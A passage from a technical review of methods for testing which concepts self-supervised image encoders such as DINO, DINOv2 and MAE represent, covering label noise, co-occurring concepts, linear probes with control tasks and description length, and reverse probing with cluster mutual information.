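Laina and colleagues argue that the experts' errors are small compared with the noise in the relationship between concepts and representations. This is plausible for common objects, but less so for some other groups of concepts. The texture expert was trained on close-up images and assigns every photograph exactly one of 47 textures, even if the photograph shows several or none. Laina and colleagues also describe the sentiment expert as somewhat unreliable.

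Random labelling errors lower the measured score. Suppose half the images are striped, and an encoder puts all the striped images in one cluster and all the plain ones in another. With perfect labels, cluster and label share 1 bit of information. If the expert mislabels a random 10% of the images, the measured shared information falls to 0.53 bits, although the encoder hasn't changed. The same expert labels the images for every encoder, so these errors may not affect the encoders' ranking much. But they can make textures look less well encoded than objects when the only difference is that the texture expert is less accurate.

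The problem is worse for rare concepts. If 1,000 of 100,000 images are striped, and an expert detects 95% of them but also labels 5% of the others as striped, it produces 950 correct "striped" labels and 4,950 wrong ones. Only 16% of the images it labels "striped" have stripes.

Systematic errors can instead raise a score. If an expert labels water whenever it detects a boat, an encoder that groups boats together will score higher for water. The simplest check is to label a few hundred of the test images by hand and report the expert's error rate for each concept.

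Newer models can label almost any concept someone can put into words. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes three ways: compare the image with the concept's name in a model such as CLIP, run an object detector that accepts free text, or ask a vision-language model a yes-or-no question. These methods are convenient, but *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) warns that their answers can be erratic, so the answers need the same check by hand.

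A language model can also write the vocabulary. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses one to list concepts for each class in a dataset, then removes near-synonyms. One of the prompts is for the things most commonly seen around the class, so the vocabulary includes many concepts that tend to appear together.

### Concepts that occur together

Boats are usually on water, so an encoder that represents only boats or only water can appear to represent both. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, found 2,209 images in COCO-Stuff with both skis and a person, and only 29 with skis and no person. A linear probe for skis could label nearly all of these images correctly by detecting people in snow.

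To measure how much a "ski" classifier depends on the presence of a person, researchers take the images that contain skis and divide the classifier's average predicted probability of "ski" in those with a person by its average in those without one. If these averages are 0.8 and 0.2, the ratio is 4, and the classifier probably depends heavily on the person. A ratio near 1 suggests that it doesn't. The estimate is rough if few images show skis without a person. With 29 such images, an accuracy of 50% has a 95% interval from about 32% to 68%.

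Even colour labels can be predicted from something other than colour. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) collected images of 708 kinds of object and labelled each kind with its usual colour. They trained linear probes on some kinds and tested them on others. With the largest DINOv2 model, the probe predicted the right colour 80.6% of the time. After they converted the images to grey and evened out the brightness, it was still right 48.0% of the time, while always guessing the most common colour would be right about 14% of the time. If most of the yellow images in a test set are bananas and lemons, a probe may score well on "yellow" partly because the model recognises fruit.

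Oneata and colleagues found a similar problem with taste. Everything in their data that "tastes good" is food, and food is easy to recognise by sight. For DINOv2, the probe's score for a property correlated at 0.55 with how far that property was confined to a single broad category, such as food or animals.

Species-level bird labels make the problem worse because they tie each attribute to every other feature of the species. Saralajew and colleagues trained attribute detectors that used only small patches of the image, so they could see which part of the image each detector relied on. With species-level labels, the detectors predicted attributes of the body, wings and tail from the head.

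An evaluator can detect much of this by scoring the exceptions separately, such as boats on land and water without boats. If there are too few exceptions, the evaluator can instead edit one concept out of an image and compare the two versions, as Klotz and colleagues do.

### How many red apples remain

An encoder might represent a combination, such as "red apple", without representing "red" or "apple" separately. Testing this requires enough images of the combination, but there are often surprisingly few.

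Suppose a set has 50,000 images, of which 5% (2,500) are labelled "red" and 1% (500) are labelled "apple". If the labels are independent, we can expect 50,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 25 images to have both. If the evaluator keeps 20% of the images for testing, only about 5 of them will be red apples, and each one will change the measured accuracy on red apples by about 20 points. Requiring a third independent label that applies to 5% of images, such as "shiny", would leave about one image in the whole set.

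Real labels are rarely independent, and the counts depend on how many of the apples are red:

| Share of apples that are red | Red apples | Other apples | Other red images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 25 | 475 | 2,475 |
| 40% | 200 | 300 | 2,300 |
| 95% | 475 | 25 | 2,025 |

If 40% of the apples are red, every group is large enough to be useful. If 95% are red, there are plenty of red apples but only 25 others with which to test whether the encoder distinguishes red apples from apples in general. Some combinations, such as blue apples, are also much rarer than they would be if colour and object were independent.

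Whole-image labels add another difficulty, because an image of a green apple on a red tablecloth is labelled both "red" and "apple". With pixel labels, researchers can avoid this by requiring the two labels to overlap. They can't do this with the expert labels of Laina and colleagues, which don't include locations.

Checking every combination by hand is impractical, since 1,343 labels form about 900,000 pairs. But an evaluator who makes a claim about a particular combination should report how many images the claim is based on.

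### Labels that are too coarse, too fine or too dominant

COCO has one label for dogs, while ImageNet has labels for many breeds. If an encoder separates the breeds, several clusters will get the same description from COCO's labels, just as both horn clusters were described as "French horn". Many clusters with the same description are therefore a sign that the vocabulary is too coarse.

Fine labels add little if the encoder doesn't separate the classes they distinguish. Laina and colleagues found that general object labels gave about as much information about MoCo-v1's clusters as ImageNet's finer classes did. They think this is because the clusters don't follow distinctions such as dog breeds.

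If every encoder scores poorly on a concept, the label may be too fine or too noisy. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes on a network that had learned from ImageNet labels. They used average precision, which is high when images with a concept rank above those without it, and adjusted it for how common each concept is. The median was 2.3% for CUB's attributes and 65.9% for its species. The comparison is partly unfair to the attributes, because the species score comes from a model trained for that task, but the attributes were clearly hard to predict.

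People also recognise concepts less reliably when the list is long. In a study with 125 crowdworkers, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that participants recognised 72% of the concepts present in an image when they had 8 to consider, but only 57% when they had 32. CUB has 312 attributes, so some of its labels are probably wrong for the same reason. Asking a second person to label a sample would help show whether a low score is due to the encoder or the labels.

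One set of labels can also dominate the result. Laina and colleagues found that the clusters of the best encoders follow ImageNet's classes closely, so a single score over all their labels mostly reflects those classes. An encoder could score well while encoding materials or textures poorly. Laina and colleagues therefore also report results without the ImageNet labels and for each group of concepts. Some of the ImageNet labels' influence remains even after they are removed, because a linear model can predict an image's ImageNet class from the expert labels 46.8% of the time.

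### The choice of images

Two sets of images with the same concept labels can give different results. Ramaswamy and colleagues analysed one scene classifier with the ADE20K part of Broden and then with the Pascal part. Of the 123 units they labelled with both, 60 received very different names. For example, one was "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal. They suspect this is because the concepts are not equally common in the two sets. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20K images. A result is more convincing if it holds on both sets.

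They recommend test images similar to those the model trained on. This is reasonable for explaining how a model behaves on familiar images, but it can make an encoder look better than it is in a comparison. Oquab and colleagues assembled DINOv2's training set by searching the web for images similar to those in existing datasets. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) reproduces the full list of these datasets, which includes CUB, DTD, ADE20K and Pascal. Oquab and colleagues obtained a million images similar to CUB's 5,994 training photographs. ImageNet and images chosen for their similarity to it make up 79% of the training set.

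Oquab and colleagues removed near-duplicates of the benchmarks' test images from DINOv2's training data, and DINOv2 trains without labels, so it hasn't memorised the test answers. But it has trained on far more images like those in Broden and CUB than an encoder trained only on ImageNet has. If it scores higher on textures, the reason could be its training method or the million training images that resemble DTD.

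The same concern applies to newer encoders. Siméoni and colleagues also selected part of DINOv3's training data by similarity to existing datasets. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) follows the DINOv2 recipe with many of the same datasets, including ADE20K and Pascal.

The best check is to test the encoders on newly collected photographs of the same concepts. If one encoder's score drops much more than another's, its advantage probably depended on familiar images. For birds, *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020), a study of how models distinguish similar categories, provides 19,698 new photographs of the CUB species. These have only species labels, so an evaluator would still have to label the attributes.

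## Reading out one concept at a time with linear probes

To test for concepts such as "striped" and "wooden", the evaluator trains one linear probe per concept on the frozen vectors and tests it on new images. High scores are easy to get this way, but it is hard to tell how much of a score comes from the encoder and how much from the probe.

### The procedure

The evaluator first runs every image through the encoder and saves the vectors. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and computes a vector, or token, for each patch at every layer, so there are several vectors to choose from. Most vision transformers also have a class token, an extra vector that summarizes the whole image. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) tests its encoders with linear probes on the class token and on the average of the patch tokens, and with "attentive"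 probes, which learn how much weight to give each patch. An attentive probe should be better at finding a concept that fills only a small part of the image, but it also has more freedom to learn the concept itself instead of reading it from the encoder's vectors.

The last layer isn't always the best. Chen and colleagues found that the scores of several encoders, especially MAE, fell in the final layers. An evaluator who tries every layer should use separate validation images to choose between them.

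The split between training and test images probably matters more than either choice. If zebras appear on both sides of the split, a probe can score well on "striped" just by recognising zebras. Keeping all images of one kind of object on the same side prevents this. Chen and colleagues divided their 708 kinds of object into five groups and tested on each group in turn after training on the other four. Oneata and colleagues also tested each property on kinds of object that the probe had not trained on. Training on similar objects can still help, so a probe trained on lemons may do better on grapefruit.

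The probe converts its linear score w·z + b into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(w·z + b)), that the image has the concept. The evaluator compares the probe's accuracy with that of a baseline that ignores the image and always gives the most common answer. For Chen and colleagues, this baseline always answers "white" and is right 14.0% of the time.

Accuracy is nearly useless for rare concepts. If 1% of images are striped, always answering "no" is 99% accurate. Oneata and colleagues therefore use F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P (precision) is the share of "yes" answers that are right and R (recall) is the share of striped images that the probe finds. Answering "yes" to a random 1% of the images gives a precision and recall of about 1%, so F1 is about 0.01. Other studies measure accuracy on equal numbers of images with and without the concept, or report the AUC, which is the probability that the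 probe ranks a random image with the concept above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 on both measures.

### Finding a concept or learning it

A probe can beat its baseline even if the encoder doesn't represent the concept. If each vector has 1,024 numbers, a linear probe can almost always fit any yes-or-no labelling of 1,000 training images, including a random one. Some of what it learns can carry over to new images of the same kinds of object.

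Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They worked on language, with probes that predicted a word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave each distinct word a random tag from the same 45, and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. Grammar is no help with these control labels, so the probe has to learn them word by word. They then defined:

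selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the control labels, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe's extra 0.1 points on the real labels are poor evidence that it found more grammar in the vectors, because it could learn almost any labelling. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining such probes, didn't improve selectivity.

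The same doubt applies to larger probes on images. *Objectives Matter* (2023) reports that replacing a linear probe with a three-layer one on MAE's frozen class token raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.33 points, and concludes that the token contains class information that a linear probe can't extract. That may well be right, but the larger probe might just have been better at learning the classes, and control labels would help rule this out.

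For images, the natural counterpart of a word is a kind of object. Suppose an evaluator has 20 photographs of each of 100 kinds of object, and 30 of the kinds are wooden. Always answering "not wooden" gives a baseline accuracy of 70%. A probe trained on 15 photographs of each kind scores 94% on the other five. The evaluator then labels 30 randomly chosen kinds "wooden" instead and trains a new probe, which scores 88%. The selectivity is only 6 points, so most of the first probe's 24-point lead over the baseline could come from recognising kinds of object.

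If the evaluator instead tests the probe on kinds it has not trained on, it cannot predict the control labels, because a chair's random label is unrelated to a spoon's. A score of 82% on the real labels would then be 12 points above the baseline, and memorising kinds could not explain it. Splitting by kind therefore serves much of the purpose of control labels. Oneata and colleagues call their score "selectivity" but subtract the F1 expected from guessing instead of training a control probe. With their split, the two methods should give nearly the same score.

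Neither method stops a probe from using a broader category. If most furniture is wooden, a probe for "wooden" can do well by detecting furniture, even on new kinds. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models. It predicts which of a model's internal states will succeed in a later test, and states from early in the chain of reasoning succeed more often. One of its controls therefore shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so a probe that relies only on position gains nothing over its control. Someone evaluating image representations could likewise shuffle the "wooden" labels among the kinds of furniture, and separately among the kinds of tool. None of the image studies described here trains a probe on control labels of either sort.

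Selectivity has critics too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that works by prompting a language model. The probe reached 74.5% on control labels, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real labels. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, though other tests indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone, because a representation that makes each word easy to identify also makes random labels for words easy to learn. Likewise, an image encoder that puts each kind of object in a tight cluster would make a probe less selective. Low selectivity therefore doesn't prove that a concept is absent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes it to mean that we can't tell what the probe used.

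An untrained encoder gives a second baseline. The evaluator keeps the network's design, sets its weights at random, and trains the same probes on its vectors. Any success must then come from the pixels, the design or the probe. Oneata and colleagues have already done this for images with SigLIP, an encoder normally trained on images paired with text. Averaged over their 278 properties, the untrained version scored 15.4 points of F1 above guessing, almost a third of the trained version's 50.1. DINOv2 scored 44.5 and MAE 35.6, but their designs differ from SigLIP's, so a strict comparison would need an untrained version of each.

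### Counting the effort a probe needs

Probes trained on two encoders' vectors can reach the same final accuracy even if the concept is much easier to learn from one of them. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this difficulty in bits. They imagine that Alice has the vectors and the labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as short a message as possible. The better the vectors predict the labels, the shorter the message.

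In their "online code", Alice sends the first t₁ labels without any prediction, which costs log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on those labels and use them to compress the next batch, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. If a probe gives the right label a probability p, that label costs −log₂ p bits. The total is:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label given vector and all earlier batches)

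Here is an invented example with 1,600 images, half of them striped:

| Batch | Images the probe has trained on | Encoder A, bits per label | Encoder B, bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Next 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Next 200 | 200 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Next 400 | 400 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Last 800 | 800 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | | 510 bits | 750 bits |

Sending the labels without prediction would take 1,600 bits. The two encoders are equally good by the last batch, but the probe needed many more labels to learn stripes from encoder B. The evaluator should put each kind of object entirely in one batch, so that the probe can't benefit from having seen that kind in an earlier batch.

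Voita and Titov also use a "variational code", in which Alice sends the probe itself and then the labels, so the code length directly includes the probe's complexity. This length is KL(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ p(label given vector)], where α is a distribution over probe weights agreed in advance, β is the distribution after training, and the expectation is over weights drawn from β. The KL term measures how far β has moved from α. The online code is easier to compute because it uses ordinary probes, and the two codes gave similar results.

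In one of their tests, on ELMo's lowest layer, a probe was more accurate on the control labels (96.3%) than on the real parts of speech (93.7%). The online code was still much shorter for the real labels, at 173,000 bits against 302,000. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the control labels in eight, while the description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten. Description length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. For part of speech, accuracy was 97.8% with the trained network and 95.7% with an untrained one, while the codes were 192,000 and 294,000 bits long.

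These results are all from language. Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023), in *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*, applied description length to pretrained vision encoders, though on standard tasks rather than attributes. They combine the predictions of several probes of different complexity, giving more weight to those that have done well so far. A simple probe can therefore get more weight while labels are scarce, and a larger one can get more later, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose one probe in advance. They report that comparing encoders by accuracy, by contrast, gives inconsistent results when the probe changes.

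The usable information of Xu and colleagues approaches the problem from another side. It is how much the vector lowers the best average loss within a family V of permitted probes:

I_V(vector → label) = H_V(label) − H_V(label given vector)

In the example above, the first term is 1 bit because half the images are striped, and the second is estimated at 0.2 bits from the last batch. Both encoders therefore have about 0.8 bits of usable information about stripes, even though their description lengths differ. Xu and colleagues also bound the error of such estimates. The error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N images and is larger for more flexible families of probe.

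This makes the probe part of the definition rather than answering the doubt about probes. Whatever a linear probe can do with the vectors counts as usable. *Conditional probing* (2021) gives a stricter version that measures only the information a representation adds to a chosen baseline. For colour, the baseline could be the object's category, so a probe would get no credit for learning that most leaves are green. That paper comes from language research, and published uses of either measure on image concepts are hard to find.

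### Visual words, 2021

Basaj, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Self-Supervised Image Representations with Visual Probing*, were among the first to bring probing tasks from language research to self-supervised image encoders. They treated an image as a sentence. They cut each image into superpixels, which are small regions of similar pixels, and used k-means to group the superpixels into "visual words". The grouping used vectors from GoogLeNet, a network trained with labels, so that the words wouldn't favour any of the encoders under test. They kept 100 words, drawn from 55 ImageNet classes of animals, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and fruit.

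They then trained linear probes on four encoders to predict which words an image contains, how many different words it contains, how large a superpixel is, and whether one superpixel has been replaced with one from another image. The table gives the AUC for each task:

| Encoder | ImageNet accuracy | Which words | How many words | Superpixel size | Replaced region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v1 | 60.6% | 0.790 | 0.868 | 0.937 | 0.559 |
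| SimCLR v2 | 71.7% | 0.800 | 0.877 | 0.964 | 0.625 |
| BYOL | 72.3% | 0.795 | 0.876 | 0.961 | 0.615 |
| SwAV | 75.3% | 0.761 | 0.838 | 0.956 | 0.530 |

SwAV has the highest ImageNet accuracy but the lowest score on three of the four probing tasks. Basaj and colleagues conclude that the probing scores don't correlate with ImageNet accuracy. Four encoders are too few to establish that, but they do show that the best encoder on ImageNet isn't necessarily the best on every probing task.

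The high scores for superpixel size mean little, because each superpixel appears on a grey background and the probe only has to estimate how much of the image is grey. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) warns of a similar shortcut in its own test of whether vision transformers encode the length of written words, since a word's width alone gives the answer. The word scores are more interesting, but the comparison covers only trained encoders, so we don't know how much of the 0.76–0.80 an untrained one would reach. In a user study, people described the best-predicted words as having distinct, uneven textures, which even an untrained network may preserve.

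The low scores for replaced regions don't extend to every kind of alteration. In *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave encoders an original photograph and two versions with the same local textures but a scrambled layout. MAE and CLIP placed the original furthest from the other two much more often than encoders trained on ImageNet labels did. This test measures distances between vectors without a probe, and it changes the whole image instead of one small region.

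### Objects, parts, materials and textures in DINO and MAE

In *Which Direction to Choose?*, Kaltampanidis, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2025) trained a separate probe for each named concept in Broden, which covers objects, parts, materials, textures and scenes. The probes used the vectors of single patches, and the study compared five such vectors from the last layer of each encoder. Three are the query, key and value that each patch produces in the layer's attention step. The network compares queries with keys to determine which patches should influence each other, then passes values between them. The other two are the patch's vector before and after the layer's final processing block.

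Each probe was trained to separate patches with a concept from patches with other concepts of the same category, such as wood from other materials. The negative examples that were hardest for the probe to classify were repeatedly added during training. The probes were tested on separate images, and the scores were balanced so that chance accuracy is 50%.

The keys were the best choice overall for DINO, and gave the highest accuracy for MAE as well, at 72.1% for both encoders. The F1 scores show more of a difference:

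| Category | DINO (keys) | MAE (best vector) |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | 0.817 | 0.734 (keys) |
| Materials | 0.786 | 0.727 (keys) |
| Textures | 0.765 | 0.734 (final output) |
| Objects | 0.682 | 0.606 (final output) |
| Scenes | 0.637 | 0.676 (final output) |

DINO leads in every category except scenes. (Kaltampanidis and colleagues give the scene gap as 0.13, but the scores they report differ by only 0.04.) DINO's scores are highest for parts, but this doesn't mean that it encodes parts better than scenes. Telling one part from other parts may be an easier task, and a scene label covers the whole image, so a "kitchen" patch may show only wall. The encoders also differ in more than their training method. The DINO model has 21 million parameters and uses patches 8 pixels wide, while the MAE model has 86 million and uses patches 16 pixels wide. Smaller patches could help with small parts, whatever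 the training method.

They also tested whole images by training a probe on the class token for each of 200 ImageNet classes. Probes on DINO's final output reached 94.6% accuracy, but probes on most of MAE's vectors scored about 50%, no better than chance. They suggest MAE did poorly because its loss never involves the class token, and they advise against using MAE's class token for classification.

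A second test makes me doubt that explanation, or at least that it is final. The test averages the vectors of 500 images from a class and accepts new images within a certain angle of the average. MAE's keys reached 81.2%, so the information was there in a simple form that the probe failed to find. The scale of the vectors may have caused the failure, since a standard normalisation step raised the probe's accuracy on one of DINO's vectors from 71.4% to 94.0%. A probe that scores at chance may have failed to train, so an evaluator should normalise the vectors and try again before concluding that a concept is missing.

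### Typical colour without visible colour

Chen and colleagues could read an object's typical colour in grey images from five smaller encoders of similar size, as well as from the largest DINOv2 model. Greying the images and evening out the brightness lowered the smaller encoders' scores by 33 to 40 points, but all five stayed between 40.2% and 43.8%, about three times the 14.0% baseline. The differences between the five are well within the margin of error. MAE, which trains on images alone, reached 40.3%, close to CLIP's 41.5%, so the result doesn't depend on captions.

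Greying an image might leave traces of its colour, so a control test used photographs of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue strawberry. After greying, a probe for the colour in the original photograph scored close to its baseline, while a probe for the object's typical colour scored well above its own. The remaining signal therefore comes from the object, not from leftover colour in the pixels.

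They then trained a second probe to identify the object, and looked up the typical colour of the predicted object, even when the prediction was wrong. In the later layers of four of the encoders, this colour matched the colour probe's prediction about 55–65% of the time. The two probes seem to rely on much of the same information. When the encoder's vector for an object resembles a lemon's, the colour probe tends to predict "yellow".

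This is good evidence that typical colour can be read from grey images, but it doesn't show whether the encoder holds the colour or the probe learns it. The probe trains on hundreds of other objects with their colours, and could learn that things with leafy textures are usually green. Chen and colleagues accept that texture and material remain in the grey images, and claim only that colour is readable through the representation of the object. A further test could use an encoder trained entirely on grey images. Since that encoder would never have received any colour, any typical colour a probe could read from it would have to come from regularities in shape and texture.

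### Why the average over probes is not a single score

Averaging the hundreds of probes for each encoder gives a fair summary of performance on one list of concepts, but the result depends on the list. Suppose encoder A scores 90% on every object and 60% on every texture, while encoder B scores 70% on objects and 80% on textures. On a vocabulary of 400 objects and 47 textures, A averages 87% and B averages 71%. If we instead give the two categories equal weight, both average 75%, and we can't tell from the encoders which weighting is right.

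Probe scores can't simply be added, even when they are measured in bits, because concepts overlap. If the striped images in a set are exactly the zebra images, probes for "striped" and "zebra" could each find 1 bit of information, but the two labels together contain only 1 bit, so adding the scores counts it twice. The sum can also be too low, because a vector may reveal whether two labels agree without revealing either one, and separate probes would then find nothing.

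High scores are also easier to reach for some concepts than for others. In Oneata and colleagues' data, "is a mammal" was the easiest property for every type of model and "different sizes" was the hardest, a difference that reflects the labels as well as the encoders. Finally, the average score doesn't measure how much of the representation the listed concepts cover. An encoder could score well on every concept while most of the variation in its vectors reflected something not on the list. A reverse probe avoids several of these problems by using all the labels together to predict an image's cluster.

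### Why a readable concept may not be a used one

A probe shows that a linear classifier can read a concept, but not that anything else uses it. For example, probes could read some properties from the untrained SigLIP encoder, which had not learned to use them.

In a more practical example, Chen and colleagues tested three vision-language models, which pass an image encoder's output to a language model. They showed the models grey images of objects and asked for each object's typical colour in one word. They also trained colour probes on the language models' internal vectors for the images.

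| Model | Best probe accuracy | Accuracy of the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo | 42.7% | 44.5% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 40.6% | 25.6% |
| PaliGemma | 43.2% | 4.1% |

PaliGemma has the highest probe score but by far the worst answers. This may be partly due to how it responds to the question, since Chen and colleagues caution that answers also reflect habits and formatting. Still, anyone who relied on the probe would have badly overestimated how well the model could report typical colours.

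An evaluator can also wrongly conclude that a model has lost a concept because a probe fails to read it. In Molmo and mPLUG-Owl, training the combined model made objects and colours harder to read from the vision encoder, but probes could read much of this information again in later parts of the model. To find out whether a model uses a concept, an evaluator has to change that concept in the vectors and check whether the model's output changes with it.

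## Predicting the representation from the concepts

Laina and colleagues proposed reverse probing in 2022 to get one score for a whole vocabulary. The evaluator clusters images by their vectors, then trains a single linear model to predict each image's cluster from all its concept labels at once. If the model predicts well, the encoder groups images in a way that the vocabulary can describe.

### The procedure

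Laina and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet's training images. For a ResNet-50 they used the 2,048 numbers from the final pooling layer, and for a vision transformer the 768 numbers of the class token. They rescaled every coordinate to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then ran k-means with K = 1,000 clusters. They did this five times for each encoder and averaged the results.

Each image's labels form a vector y of 2,343 zeros and ones, made up of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and the 1,343 labels from expert classifiers. The probe computes a score for every cluster, s_k = w_k·y + b_k, and converts the scores into probabilities:

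q(k | y) = exp(s_k) / Σⱼ exp(s_j)

Laina and colleagues used 80% of the images for training and 20% for testing, and held out a fifth of the training images for validation. Training the probe took only minutes on one graphics processor, because its inputs are stored labels rather than images.

### From the probe's loss to bits

Let C be an image's cluster and Y its labels. The aim is to estimate their mutual information:

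I(C; Y) = H(C) − H(C | Y)

The first term depends only on the sizes of the clusters. For 1,000 clusters of equal size, it is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The second term is the uncertainty that remains about the cluster when the labels are known. It depends on the true probability p of each cluster given each combination of labels, and 2,343 labels allow far too many combinations to estimate these probabilities by counting.

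The probe's probabilities q take their place. Its cross-entropy loss is the average of −log₂ q(C | Y), and it splits into two parts:

cross-entropy = H(C | Y) + average of KL(p ‖ q)

The KL term measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. The loss is therefore an upper bound on H(C | Y), which gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

I(C; Y) ≥ H(C) − cross-entropy

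For example, if two clusters are equal in size and the first is three-quarters striped while the second is one-quarter striped, the true value is 0.19 bits, as before. A probe that correctly gives the likelier cluster a probability of 75% has a loss of 0.81 bits, so the estimate is exact. An overconfident probe that gives it 90% has a loss of 0.94 bits, and the estimate drops to 0.06 bits.

The bound applies to the average loss on new images. A probe can memorise the clusters of its training images and get a loss below H(C | Y) on them, which would make the estimate too high. Even with held-out images, the estimate can be slightly above the true value by chance if the test set is small.

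The estimate is also a lower bound on the information that the full vectors share with the labels, because each cluster assignment is computed from the vector and can't contain more information about the labels than the vector does. A low score can therefore mean that the vectors don't reflect the concepts, that k-means discarded the relevant differences, or that the linear probe missed the relationship. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that restricting the permitted predictors can't lower the remaining entropy.

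### Four clusters of coloured shapes

Suppose an encoder puts red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles in four tight clusters of equal size. H(C) is then 2 bits.

| Labels the probe receives | Remaining uncertainty | Information explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Shape | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Colour | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Shape and colour | 0 bits | 2 bits |

If the probe is given only the label "square", two clusters remain equally likely, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains. With both labels, a linear model can identify the cluster. If colour is coded as u = 1 for red and −1 for blue, and shape as v = 1 for square and −1 for circle, the scores 3(u + v), 3(−u + v), 3(u − v) and 3(−u − v) give the correct cluster a probability of 99.5%. Larger weights bring it as close to 100% as desired.

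The positions of the clusters don't affect this result, but they strongly affect a forward probe, which predicts labels from vectors. Laina and colleagues report that forward probes score 100% for shape and 50% for colour when clusters of the same colour sit at opposite corners. A line that cuts off one corner would get colour right 75% of the time, but the usual training loss is lowest when the probe gives both colours equal probability for every image. The forward probes' average score is 75%, while the reverse probe still explains all 2 bits.

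Reverse probing can detect a combination such as "red square" in an encoder that has no simple direction for "red". It doesn't need a separate probe for every pair of labels, but a combination must still appear in enough images to affect the clusters and train the weights.

### Concepts that a reverse probe misses

A forward probe can also succeed where a reverse probe fails. In the stretched six-image encoder, a linear probe could still detect stripes perfectly, but k-means split the images by brightness, so the label "striped" would give 0 bits of information about an image's cluster. The rescaling that Laina and colleagues apply before k-means would undo that stretch, but it might not help with a concept spread thinly over many coordinates.

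Something similar happens in real encoders. Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2023), in *No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery*, generated images of simple objects that vary independently in shape, texture, colour and number, with ten possible values for each. They ran k-means with ten clusters and matched the clusters to the values as favourably as possible, so guessing would score slightly above 10%. The table gives the accuracies in per cent:

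| Encoder | Shape | Texture | Colour | Number of objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 98.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 12.8 |
| DINO | 86.2 | 16.0 | 11.5 | 13.0 |
| MAE | 13.5 | 15.1 | 64.7 | 13.9 |

DINOv2's clusters follow shape almost perfectly and ignore colour. Its vectors still contain colour information, since Chen and colleagues could predict objects' colours from them with a linear probe, and did much worse after removing the visible colour. Vaze and colleagues removed the three directions along which MAE's vectors vary most and clustered again. Accuracy on shape rose almost sevenfold, so the vectors already contained shape information, but colour had dominated the distances between them.

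Vaze and colleagues point out that ten clusters can't match both shape and colour when the two vary independently and have ten values each. More clusters could capture both, but k-means would still divide the images along the directions of greatest variation first.

The reverse probe can also fail because it is linear. Suppose one cluster contains the red squares and blue circles, and the other contains the blue squares and red circles. The two labels together determine the cluster, so the mutual information is 1 bit. However, neither label is informative alone, and a linear model can only add their separate effects. Its best prediction is therefore 50% for each cluster, which captures none of the mutual information.

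This failure requires two mixed clusters, one of red squares and blue circles and the other of blue squares and red circles. If the blue squares and red circles each had their own cluster, a linear model could pick out the remaining mixed one. Adding "red square" to the vocabulary as a label would help, as would a more flexible probe, though that would overfit more easily. I wouldn't count this failure heavily against the method, because people would probably struggle to name a cluster of red squares and blue circles too.

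The two kinds of probe can disagree because usable information depends on the direction of prediction. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary mutual information, which is the same in both directions. Xu and colleagues give an extreme example from cryptography, where some functions are easy to compute but impossible to reverse in practice.

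### Choosing the number of clusters

A score in bits is meaningful only if the number of clusters, K, is stated. The maximum score is log₂ K, so increasing K from 1,000 to 3,000 raises it from about 10.0 bits to 11.6. In the extreme case where every image is its own cluster, the clusters share as much information with the labels as the original vectors do.

Laina and colleagues fixed K at 1,000 for their main comparison, then tried values from 500 to 3,000. The ranking stayed mostly the same from 1,000 upwards, although BYOL caught up with the top encoders as K grew and PCL-v2 fell in the ranking. An evaluator should therefore report results for several values of K, particularly if the conclusion depends on a small difference.

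### Normalised and adjusted mutual information

Normalised mutual information (NMI) puts the score on a scale from 0 to 1, which papers often multiply by 100. The usual version divides by the mean of the two entropies:

NMI(U, V) = I(U; V) / mean(H(U), H(V))

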